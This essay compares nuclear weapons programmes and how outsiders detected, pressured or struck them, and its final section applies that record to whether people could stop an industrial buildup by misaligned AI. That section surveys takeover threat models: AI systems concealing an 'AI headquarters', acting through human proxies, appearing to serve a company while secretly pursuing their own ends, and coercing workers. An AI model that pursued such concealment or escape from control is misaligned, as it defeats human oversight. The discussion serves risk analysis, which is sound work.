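Much of the uncertainty is about what Iran kept, and a rough calculation shows why this matters. Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges. Suppose only 200 survived, or Iran had that many in storage, and each does one unit of separative work a year.

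- Starting from natural uranium, one bomb's worth takes about 5,000 units, so 200 machines would need 25 years.
- Starting from uranium already enriched to 60%, it takes about 56 units, so the same machines would need about three and a half months.

If Iran's whole stock of 60% uranium survived, 200 centrifuges could bring it to weapons grade in under three years. Iran would still need a hidden hall with power, engineers to connect the centrifuges, a workshop to turn the uranium gas into metal, and a working bomb design. Those steps could easily take longer than the enrichment. But destroying 99% of the centrifuges would not undo the enrichment they had already done on the stockpile, which was nearly all that ten bombs required.

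The number of surviving machines is unknown. The IAEA had been without its cameras since 2022, so some machines may never have been in the bombed halls.

### The uninspected stockpile

Iran suspended the IAEA's access to the bombed sites after the strikes and has not restored it. The agency's guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month. The agency told its members in a June 2026 report that it could not provide any information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). It also could not say whether Iran had stopped enriching.

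The position was the same in November. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that nothing technical prevented the inspectors from returning.

Iran replied that the attacks had caused the standoff. It said the United States, a member of the IAEA's board, could use what inspectors learned to choose new targets. It also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. The objection is self-serving, because the same secrecy would protect a bomb project, and Iran's safeguards agreement still requires it to admit inspectors. But it isn't absurd, because if the uranium survived in a tunnel, an inspection report giving its location would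 be very useful to someone planning to bomb it.

The IAEA's most specific worry is the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency wrote on 13 November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran is also thought to store much of its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance and asked for access "in light of this activity", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The association thinks the agency may fear that Iran is moving uranium to the new plant.

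The bombing therefore reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but also reduced what outsiders knew about the programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran could have produced a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium within days by using all the centrifuges at Fordow, but inspectors visited the site often and would probably have noticed soon afterwards. Since the bombing Iran has probably needed longer, but the IAEA might not find out if Iran tried. Whether the bombing left a government better off depends on how it would have responded to a warning from inspectors. A government prepared to attack as soon as inspectors reported a dash for the bomb lost a valuable warning, while one that expected to hesitate again gained more from the destruction of the enrichment halls than it lost.

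Braut-Hegghammer warned that attacks can give outsiders a false sense of security, and Iraq deliberately encouraged this after 1981 by pretending that its programme had ended when Osiraq was destroyed. Iran after 2025 is different in this respect, because the governments that bombed it, or supported the bombing, know that its stockpile is unaccounted for and say so at every meeting of the IAEA's board.

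### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the June 2025 strikes. Trump named preventing an Iranian bomb as one of his main objectives. The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many senior officials. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

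Sources disagree about how much of this second campaign targeted nuclear plants. *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) says that attackers hit several key nuclear sites again during the new war. The Reuters report published by the Jerusalem Post in November says that neither country had launched major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Both can be true if the later attacks were small, but the Reuters report makes it unlikely that the 2026 war destroyed much more of the programme.

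Iran had meanwhile started to repair and perhaps relocate its nuclear facilities. A satellite image from January 2026 shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. Pickaxe Mountain is a nearby site deep underground. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) says that Western intelligence had tracked centrifuges moving into it since the autumn of 2025. He judges that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity there, fresh American stocks of bunker-busting bombs, and accuracy to within metres.

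Trump was less definite about the evidence. Sutherland and Cleary (2026) report in *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* that when a reporter asked him in July whether Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain, he replied, "They may have, we don't have it on record". He added that the machines meant nothing without uranium and that the United States would soon hit the area. Within about a year of the first strikes, the United States again faced a visible site whose purpose was uncertain and which was becoming harder to destroy.

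Negotiators came close to a settlement in June 2026. According to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026), the nuclear talks had narrowed to limits on enrichment, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of key sites, and short-notice inspections. The two governments signed a memorandum to end the war later that month, but fighting resumed on 7 July. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that in August experts thought Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% for up to ten bombs.

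In October Vice President JD Vance told Reuters that Iran had to make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity, but did not say how large. He later wrote to Iran proposing direct talks. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the letter positive but saw no need to meet yet. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal, and moved Vance to domestic issues. A week later Araghchi said Iran wanted an agreement that ruled out another war, while Trump called its terms unacceptable, according to Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026).

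On 7 December talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The same day Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country, that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, and that Iranian experts would rebuild the damaged installations, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

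### Why the attack came in 2025

Israel had considered bombing Iran for many years. By June 2025 several things that had held it back were weaker.

Iran had long relied on allies near Israel to retaliate for it. In the autumn of 2024 Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, and destroyed much of its arsenal. In December rebels overthrew Assad in Syria, which cut Iran's main supply route to Lebanon and removed an air force and air defences from the path of Israeli jets. Israeli strikes in October had also damaged many of Iran's own air defences. Iran had fired large numbers of missiles at Israel twice that year and done limited damage. Kreps and Fuhrmann had thought that the lack of past open war made an attack on Iran less likely, but Israel and Iran had now fought openly.

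In the earlier model, such changes can lead to a strike even if nobody has learned anything new about the builder. With *p* at 0.4, *q* at 0.5 and *L* at 100, a strike prevents an expected loss of 20. It is worth making if the strike itself brings losses of 15, but not if it brings losses of 30. American participation may have raised *p* as well, since only the United States had bombs that could reach Fordow.

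Few analysts deny that Iran was weaker, but they disagree about whether its weakness was the reason for the attack or only made it possible. Israel said the danger had become urgent because Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for several bombs and was secretly working on a weapon. The IAEA had seen no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme, and in March 2025 American intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building a bomb. On this evidence, the stockpile was a good reason for alarm, but the claim that Iran had decided to build a weapon remains unproven.

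It is also disputed whether Israel attacked because diplomacy had failed. Trump had given the talks about 60 days, and Israel attacked just after that period ended. But negotiators had planned another round for 15 June, so Israel's critics say it acted to prevent a deal. Some also point to Prime Minister Netanyahu's troubles at home, which could have made a popular war attractive. Others stress Trump's return to office, since in earlier years Israel had lacked an American president willing to join an attack. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the internal records that might show which mattered most are still secret.

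Israel and the United States may also have drawn the wrong lesson from how little they suffered in the first campaign. Fuhrmann had listed closure of the Strait of Hormuz among the consequences that might deter an attack on Iran. Iran left the strait open in June 2025 but closed it when the two countries attacked again in 2026. After the Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war," but Trump said he would "do it again".

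## Across all programmes: which were stopped, attacked or left alone

Pakistan, North Korea and Iran are well known partly because nobody stopped their programmes early. To judge how often detection leads to a halt, one also has to count the programmes that ended quietly and the countries that could have built a bomb but never did.

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that Kennedy was relying on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The other four never built any.

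Robichaud thinks the great majority of countries weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. Lists of weapons programmes miss many of these decisions. The political scientists Jo and Gartzke, for example, date a suspected programme from the year the country's nuclear activities noticeably increased. They leave out Egypt because it never obtained the large reactors it would have needed for plutonium. If outsiders talk a government out of its first big purchase, the country may never appear on such a list.

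South Korea and Taiwan went further than that, and declassified American papers record how the United States stopped them.

### South Korea gives up a French plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw about 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee concluded that the United States might one day abandon him and began a secret weapons effort called Project 890.

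*The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) documents the American response. In July 1974 the embassy in Seoul had only a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted the bomb. By November, officials were warning Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered bombs to be built by 1977. South Korea was also negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The officials thought South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it broke its safeguards commitments. *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (National Security Archive, 2017) reports that early in 1975 Richard Lawless, a CIA officer in the country, noted that "something is clearly afoot".

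The State Department decided in March 1975 to oppose the programme, and the ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised against "pussy-footing". Washington first asserted that its nuclear agreement with Seoul gave it a veto over reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors, and Seoul accepted this. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, insisted on a similar veto and pressed Park to ratify the NPT. France did not much mind losing the sale. One of its officials said "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales" and asked only that the French company recover its termination costs.

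Sneider then asked South Korea to cancel the contract. He could warn that Congress would otherwise reject the loan for South Korea's next power reactor, Kori-2. The South Koreans answered that the plant was for study and that Japan was buying a much larger one, and they refused in September. American officials then told South Korea's ambassador that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, two and a half times the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb. The ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating", but South Korea refused again in October.

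Habib and Lord (1975) told Kissinger in a memorandum, *Korean Reprocessing*, that they saw "an element of bluff" in Seoul's refusals. They proposed warning Seoul that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for the Kori-2 reactor, but did not propose threatening the alliance. The State Department's science bureau was uneasy about pressing an NPT member so hard over a small plant that could have a peaceful use, and thought Park might not have decided to build a weapon. The department's intelligence bureau replied that he needed the plant for a weapons capability either way.

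American officials could therefore oppose the plant without settling what it was for, a question they did not settle about North Korea in the 1980s. Blocking a purchase also had much smaller downsides than bombing a reactor. In the earlier example of a single strike, action was worthwhile only if the chance of a bomb was above 50%. If *C* is 5 instead of 30 and nothing else changes, that threshold falls to about 8%.

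By 14 January 1976 South Korea's deputy prime minister was telling Sneider that his government had come a "long way" towards reversing its position, according to *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976). Seoul ended the negotiations with France that month, about fourteen months after the warning to Kissinger. India's test in May 1974, which alarmed both Washington and Ottawa, is a more likely reason for this speed than the heavy-water scandal Sokolski cites, because the export law that resulted from the scandal came in 1978, three years after the pressure on Seoul began.

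History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", but Project 890, South Korea's nuclear weapons programme, continued until December 1976. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (Hayes, Moon and Bruce, 2011) uses a 1978 CIA report to explain why Park suspended it. By then American pressure had gone beyond reactor loans, and the Americans had told senior South Korean officials that the programme endangered the alliance.

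The United States had also given Park reasons to feel safer. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the border zone, it sent warships and flew B-52 bombers on practice runs, a larger show of force than Park had expected. The weapons project was going badly too. Some fifty people were working on warhead design, but the CIA described "internal squabbling and technical incompetence" and little apparent progress. It thought these problems had strongly influenced Park's decision.

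Protecting South Korea gave the United States leverage over Park and weakened his reason for wanting a bomb. In a June 1975 interview quoted in *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*, he said South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American "nuclear umbrella". President Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw more troops put this arrangement at risk. South Korean officials and newspapers began discussing the bomb in public in 1977, and missile work resumed that September. But in June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of weapon design, enrichment or current efforts to obtain a reprocessing plant. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980 and wanted American recognition, scrapped what was left of the programme.

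### Taiwan stops more than once

Taiwan's programme took much longer to end. In November 1972 American intelligence judged that Taiwan meant to develop the ability to make and test a bomb, but would probably not have a deliverable weapon before 1978. Taiwan's research reactor, bought from Canada, was the same model that India used for its 1974 test and could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

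According to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), the United States learned in 1973 that Taiwan was asking Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant, and sent a team of experts. Taiwan's foreign minister assured them that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea. In 1976 the State Department had "conclusive evidence" of a secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology, and Taiwan promised to have nothing more to do with reprocessing. A few months later its nuclear research institute was in contact with a Dutch company about reprocessing. An inspector also discovered an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover.

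In March 1977 the Carter administration stopped relying on promises and demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium, and end work on enrichment, reprocessing and anything else the United States judged useful for a bomb. The next month Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave in, and American specialists came to check. In 1978 they found signs of secret enrichment work and confronted him again. Chiang complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

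Few other countries would have tolerated it. Taiwan relied on the United States for protection against China, and for reactors and fuel. Chiang had offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme. The United States had its own reason to be strict, because a Taiwanese bomb could have ruined its new relationship with China.

Even so, Taiwan tried again. Cheung interviewed Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and nuclear engineer who became a CIA informant in 1984, for *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Every few months Chang met a case officer in Taipei, answered questions and brought photographs of documents. The CIA moved him and his family to the United States in January 1988. Chiang had just died, and the Reagan administration used Chang's evidence to confront the new president, Lee Teng-hui. By 24 March Taiwan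 had stopped building a secret plutonium plant and shut down the research reactor, according to a New York Times report summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

The 1988 response to Taiwan's programme took about ten weeks, but it built on more than a decade of intrusive monitoring. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* describes the 1970s restrictions as essential to stopping the later attempt. It is less certain how close Taiwan came to a bomb. Cheung reports that experts thought the programme was near completion, while Burr writes that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium.

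### Dimona and the limits of dependence

Israel also depended on American support, but it got the bomb. In 1963 Kennedy warned its prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that this support would be in serious jeopardy if the United States could not get reliable information about the reactor at Dimona. Israel then let American scientists make short, guided visits about once a year, but they never found the underground reprocessing plant. Israel secretly had a bomb by 1967. Two years later President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would keep quiet about its weapons, and the visits ended.

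The Americans visited laboratories in both countries, but in Taiwan they also demanded that the laboratories close. Cleary concludes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that governments are most likely to give up enrichment and reprocessing if they consider their relationship with the United States vital and believe that the plants would endanger it. South Korea and Taiwan came to believe both. Israel, and later Pakistan, had good reason to doubt that Washington would carry out its threats.

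According to Hayes and colleagues, Park's staff saw that American military aid to Israel continued despite suspicions about its nuclear work, and concluded that the United States would eventually tolerate a South Korean nuclear capability too.

### Threats that worked before a programme began

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that the threat of sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible through laws such as the Symington Amendment. Sanctions have failed to halt existing programmes in that period, but Miller argues that it is misleading to judge sanctions by those programmes alone.

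Suppose that ten governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions persuades seven of them not to begin. The three that go ahead have the least to lose, so sanctions on them achieve nothing. Anyone who studied only known programmes would see three failures and miss the seven successes.

The known cases would look the same if those seven governments had never much wanted a bomb, so Miller compares countries by how much they depended on the United States for trade and security, before and after the threat became credible. He argues that since the late 1970s only inward-looking governments with little such dependence have started programmes. Taiwan's effort in the 1980s fits this argument poorly, unless it is treated as a continuation of the earlier programme. In a roundtable on Miller's later book, published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia Macdonald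 found his evidence on sanctions convincing.

South Korea's case shows that a threat can work even after a programme has begun, and leave little trace. The United States threatened to withdraw credits for the Kori-2 reactor but never had to, so the case would not appear in a list of sanctions imposed.

Countries with nuclear power stations may be easier to threaten in this way. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that they are no more likely than other countries to seek or acquire the bomb, because a power programme attracts monitoring and gives the country more to lose. South Korea, for example, had committed about $5 billion to light-water reactors by 1978, largely with American finance. Bollfrass finds that intelligence agencies struggled to assess countries with nuclear energy, which is evidence against the argument about monitoring but not the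 one about having more to lose.

If Miller is right, going easy on one country may encourage others. That effect is hard to weigh when deciding about a single programme. Officials who waived sanctions on Pakistan could see that imposing them would put their Afghan policy at risk, but could not know which other governments the waiver might encourage.

### Programmes that fail without much help

Only three of the ten later projects on Hymans's list of seventeen had succeeded when he wrote, even though the science had become public and much of the technology was for sale. He blames the failures mainly on mismanagement by the projects' own leaders.

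He rejects two common explanations for the slowdown, the NPT and a lack of money. The treaty's inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, by which time projects had been slowing down for years. The countries whose projects failed were on average richer at the start than those whose projects succeeded.

In his view, the main factor was whether scientists and engineers could run their own work. In states with strong professional institutions, politicians find it hard to interfere in technical decisions. Where one ruler controls everything, engineers have to satisfy him, and loyal but incompetent people get promoted. A ruler who badly wants a bomb interferes even more.

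China looks like a counterexample, because Mao Zedong's government was poor, isolated and highly political, yet it tested a bomb in nine years. Hymans credits the project's manager, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected his experts and finished three years ahead of schedule. Hymans argues that if Nie had been merely competent, the project would still have been under way when the Cultural Revolution began, during which many scientists ended up working on farms.

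Iraq fits the theory better. Hymans writes that its scientists were enthusiastic after Israel bombed their reactor in 1981 but later lost heart under a distrustful leadership. The former inspector Robert Kelley called the enrichment effort "a spectacular failure". Hymans doubts that Iraq was close to a bomb in 1991. He even doubts that Saddam Hussein still cared much about the project, since he kept his leading nuclear workers inside their plants as human shields when the bombing began. On this view the war ended a programme that was already failing, whereas Albright's estimate of two bombs by 1995 implies that the programme was on course to succeed.

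If only three in ten programmes succeed, waiting looks more attractive than it does in the strike model, which assumes that a builder that wants the bomb always gets it. *q* is then at most 0.3 even when intention is certain. With *p* at 0.6 and *L* at 100, a strike prevents an expected loss of only 18, well below the loss of 30 that the strike itself causes. But outsiders bombed, inspected or sanctioned some of the ten, so the figure doesn't show how many would succeed if outsiders did nothing. If a government relied on it as a reason not to act, more programmes might succeed.

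The two explanations can also work together. South Korea's poor progress made Park more willing to give in, and American pressure on foreign suppliers made his engineers' work more difficult. Hymans's case against the NPT's inspections has little bearing on an ally's private threats, which the papers from Seoul and Taipei record.

### Who attacks, and who only plans to

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. It defines an attack as the use of force against facilities related to a weapons programme, with the aim of delaying the bomb. This definition can be hard to apply. For example, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr during the 1980s, but as part of a wider campaign against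 Iranian industry.

The cases are few and closely connected. Fuhrmann's history records strikes up to 2000 on the nuclear programmes of only three countries without the bomb: Germany, Iraq and Iran. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Only the raid on Iraq falls within the period of their statistical study. Covert operations are harder to count. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, which covers 1942 to 2023, Horschig finds that preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have become more frequent overall.

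More governments planned attacks and then held back. Fuhrmann describes seven such pairings before 2000, leaving aside Israel's part in the Indian plans:

- Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona during the 1967 crisis.
- The United States considered attacking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994.
- India considered attacking Pakistan, and Pakistan considered attacking India, in the 1980s.
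- The Soviet Union considered attacking a South African enrichment plant in the 1970s and asked for American help, which it did not get.
- South Korea considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991.

In every pairing but one of the seven, the Soviet Union and South Africa, the two countries had already fought a war. In the statistical analysis, past violent conflict also makes a government more likely to attack or seriously consider it. A government has more reason to fear a bomb in the hands of a country it has fought before. Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two had never fought a major war.

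The other two predictors are a highly authoritarian target and conflicting foreign policy interests. Every strike on a country without the bomb hit an undemocratic one, although several democracies, including Britain, France and India, built nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps suggest that governments expect an unaccountable leader to be more reckless, a fear the two researchers think is often exaggerated. The pattern is weaker for plans than for strikes, since Israel and India were democracies when their neighbours considered attacking them.

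Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred attackers. That seems hard to reconcile with what happened in Washington in 1963 and 1964.

Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. His officials considered sending saboteurs from Taiwan and even using tactical nuclear weapons against China's plants. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together, but Khrushchev was not interested. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack.

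On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb, which it did a month later, than make an unprovoked attack. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recorded that if the United States found itself fighting China for some other reason, it would look closely at striking the nuclear plants.

Bundy's qualification helps reconcile the statistics with the decision. Nearly all the strikes in the data happened during wars, when the two sides were already doing each other as much harm as they could, so the added downside of hitting a nuclear plant, *C* in the model, was small. For the United States in 1964, and again over Korea thirty years later, *C* included starting a war.

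The study also treats serious plans as evidence of willingness to attack, so a government that drew up a plan and then dropped it for fear of retaliation can count in favour of the finding. Such fear may stop a government from ordering an attack even if it doesn't stop it from considering one. Fuhrmann accepts that the United States held back against both China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe.

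A third possible reason is that the countries best able to retaliate are often the ones whose bomb a rival fears most. The rival then has more reason both to attack and to hold back, so a statistical test with few cases could easily show that the risk of retaliation has no average effect on whether governments attack.

### Nine programmes compared

The table gives rough dates, because historians can reasonably disagree about when a suspicion became a clear warning. For Israel and Pakistan, the outcome listed is the year each country could first field or assemble a weapon.

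| Programme | First clear warning | Strongest outside action | Outcome | Main obstacle or source of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | About 1960 | American pressure and visits to Dimona | Bomb in 1967 | Washington would not risk the relationship |
| China | By 1962 | None; the United States considered an attack | Test in 1964 | Risk of war |
| Taiwan | 1972 | American demands, inspections and closure of plants | Ended in 1988 | Dependence on American protection and nuclear supplies |
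| South Korea | 1974 | Threats to reactor loans and the alliance | Suspended in 1976 | Dependence on American protection and finance |
| Iraq | Late 1970s | Israeli raid in 1981, war and inspections from 1991 | Ended in 1991 | Hidden plants |
| Pakistan | January 1979 | American aid cutoffs in 1979 and 1990 | Could assemble a bomb by 1987 | Washington needed its help in Afghanistan |
| North Korea | 1984 | Freeze negotiated in 1994 | Test in 2006 | Threat to Seoul and little leverage |
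| Iran | 2002 | American and Israeli strikes from June 2025 | No known bomb; unresolved in December 2026 | Disputed right to enrich, then buried plants |
| Syria | Early 2007 | Israeli raid in 2007 | Ended in 2007 | One exposed building |

Outsiders ended or suspended four of these programmes, two through an ally's pressure and two through force. A different choice of countries would change that count, so it is not a success rate. Adding Sweden, which gave up its plans, or South Africa, which dismantled its own bombs, would bring in causes absent from the table. The cases also influenced one another. India's test made the United States stricter with South Korea, and the raid on Osiraq is probably why Iran spread out its plants.

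South Korea and Taiwan have too much in common to show which of their circumstances mattered most. Both relied on American protection and foreign suppliers, and both seem to have wanted the ability to build a bomb quickly more than an arsenal. Leaders as determined as Pakistan's might have resisted the same threats.

Single cases are more useful for testing general claims. Governments sometimes act on an early warning, as the United States did in Seoul when South Korea was still years from a bomb. Dependence on a protector is not enough to stop a programme, since Israel and Pakistan both depended on American help and neither was stopped. Earlier warning does not reliably lead to a halt. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor within months of learning what it was, but North Korea carried out its first test even though American officials had known for 22 years what its reactor could produce.

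## Would an industrial buildup by a misaligned AI be stopped?

The nuclear record can test an argument about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. The argument has four steps:

1. To survive without people, AI systems would need their own robots, power stations and chip factories, and mines to supply them.
2. Building all this takes years.
3. People would see it going up.
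4. People could therefore stop it before the AI systems could do without them.

People who otherwise disagree make versions of this argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, records two speakers arguing that the computing infrastructure for advanced AI takes years to build, which gives society time "to observe, debate, and respond". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects people to lose control of AI gradually, and assumes that early detection "enables timely intervention". Some people who fear AI also think governments would find and attack an ordinary robot industry before it was finished, so a hostile AI would need something faster and better hidden, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves.

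In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems working together against humanity. He grants that if this became obvious, people could attack or shut down the places that house most of the servers. The AI systems would therefore need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. He thinks they could get one by recruiting people to own it for them, or by using a company's servers while appearing to work for the company. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time.

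The safest part of the argument is that people would see the buildup. A small centrifuge plant fits inside an ordinary building, but a chip industry and its power stations do not. The step from seeing to stopping is weaker, because the only evidence from real buildups is about states, and no AI system is known to have attempted one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example as a warning about what is unlikely to work. Pakistan and North Korea refute the general rule that governments stop the dangerous plants they can see, but we can't use them to estimate how likely governments would be to stop an AI.

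### How long AI systems will need people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that control enough machinery to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. If a plague killed everyone, they could keep the power on, repair their robots, and mine quartz to make new chips. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) called such systems plausible within five to ten years.

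Cotra later debated the forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in a published conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee has written about robots for years and thinks that they always take longer than people expect. Six years before the conversation, he watched a company's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots lack anything like the human hand, break down too often and are expensive to repair. He expects that it will take another 10 to 20 years after the first good prototype to produce 100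 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. He also doubts that AI systems would have enough knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that control software holds robots back more than their bodies do, so better AI could make existing designs much more useful. She adds that companies will train AI on the unwritten knowledge of factory workers, because chip production is already short of capacity and automating it would be profitable. Lee's examples are good evidence about how quickly people have deployed robots, but weaker evidence about a time when AI systems do much of the engineering, which is the situation Cotra has in mind. In another interview, summarised in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use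 AI to make AI safe’*, she expects that in the early 2030s AI will beat the best human experts at any remote computer task. Such systems could direct human workers to build robots, and might need no human labour within another one or two years.

Whether a buildup could be stopped may depend less on when AI systems become fully self-sufficient than on how many people they still need. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track the number as it falls, because once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could supply the labour. Lee thinks the number will stay high for a long time, because even if a machine does 99% of a job, somebody still has to be at a particular mine in Chile to do the rest.

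The number of human workers that AI systems need is a rough measure of people's leverage over them. AI systems that need tens of millions of workers depend on people even more than Taiwan depended on the United States, which made it end its nuclear weapons programme. By analogy, people should be able to make these systems stop, provided that the workers or their governments know what they are contributing to. This leverage would weaken well before AI systems could do without human workers entirely.

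People also disagree about whether AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before taking control. Michael Vermeer of RAND led a small team that studied how an AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he concludes that it would have to adopt that aim, control key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI could take control first, make people work for it, and replace them later, so the last chance to intervene could come long before it was self-sufficient.

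Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to the first step of the argument. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure", using existing computers, robots and DNA laboratories until it had built something better. In that case there might be no separate AI industry to notice. But an AI running on other people's machines would still depend on those people for electricity, so the objection weakens the case for detection more than the case for having leverage over the AI.

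### How fast the factories could multiply

According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics of rapid change expect slow factory construction and regulation to help spread the arrival of powerful AI over decades. Slow construction could also delay AI research itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models usable computing power growing by about a quarter each year. If the infrastructure can support twice the computing power needed for human-level AI by the time the software is ready, construction delays only the next step, to AI far beyond human ability. If it can support only three-quarters of what is needed, construction delays human-level AI too. The numbers are illustrative, and such a shortage would also give companies a strong reason to build faster.

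The research group Forethought thinks industrial buildup could speed up. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras, raising physical output perhaps tenfold. Then robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. Eventually, very small machines do the building. Forethought notes that many of the ways AI could take over involve new physical infrastructure, so faster growth could bring a takeover sooner.

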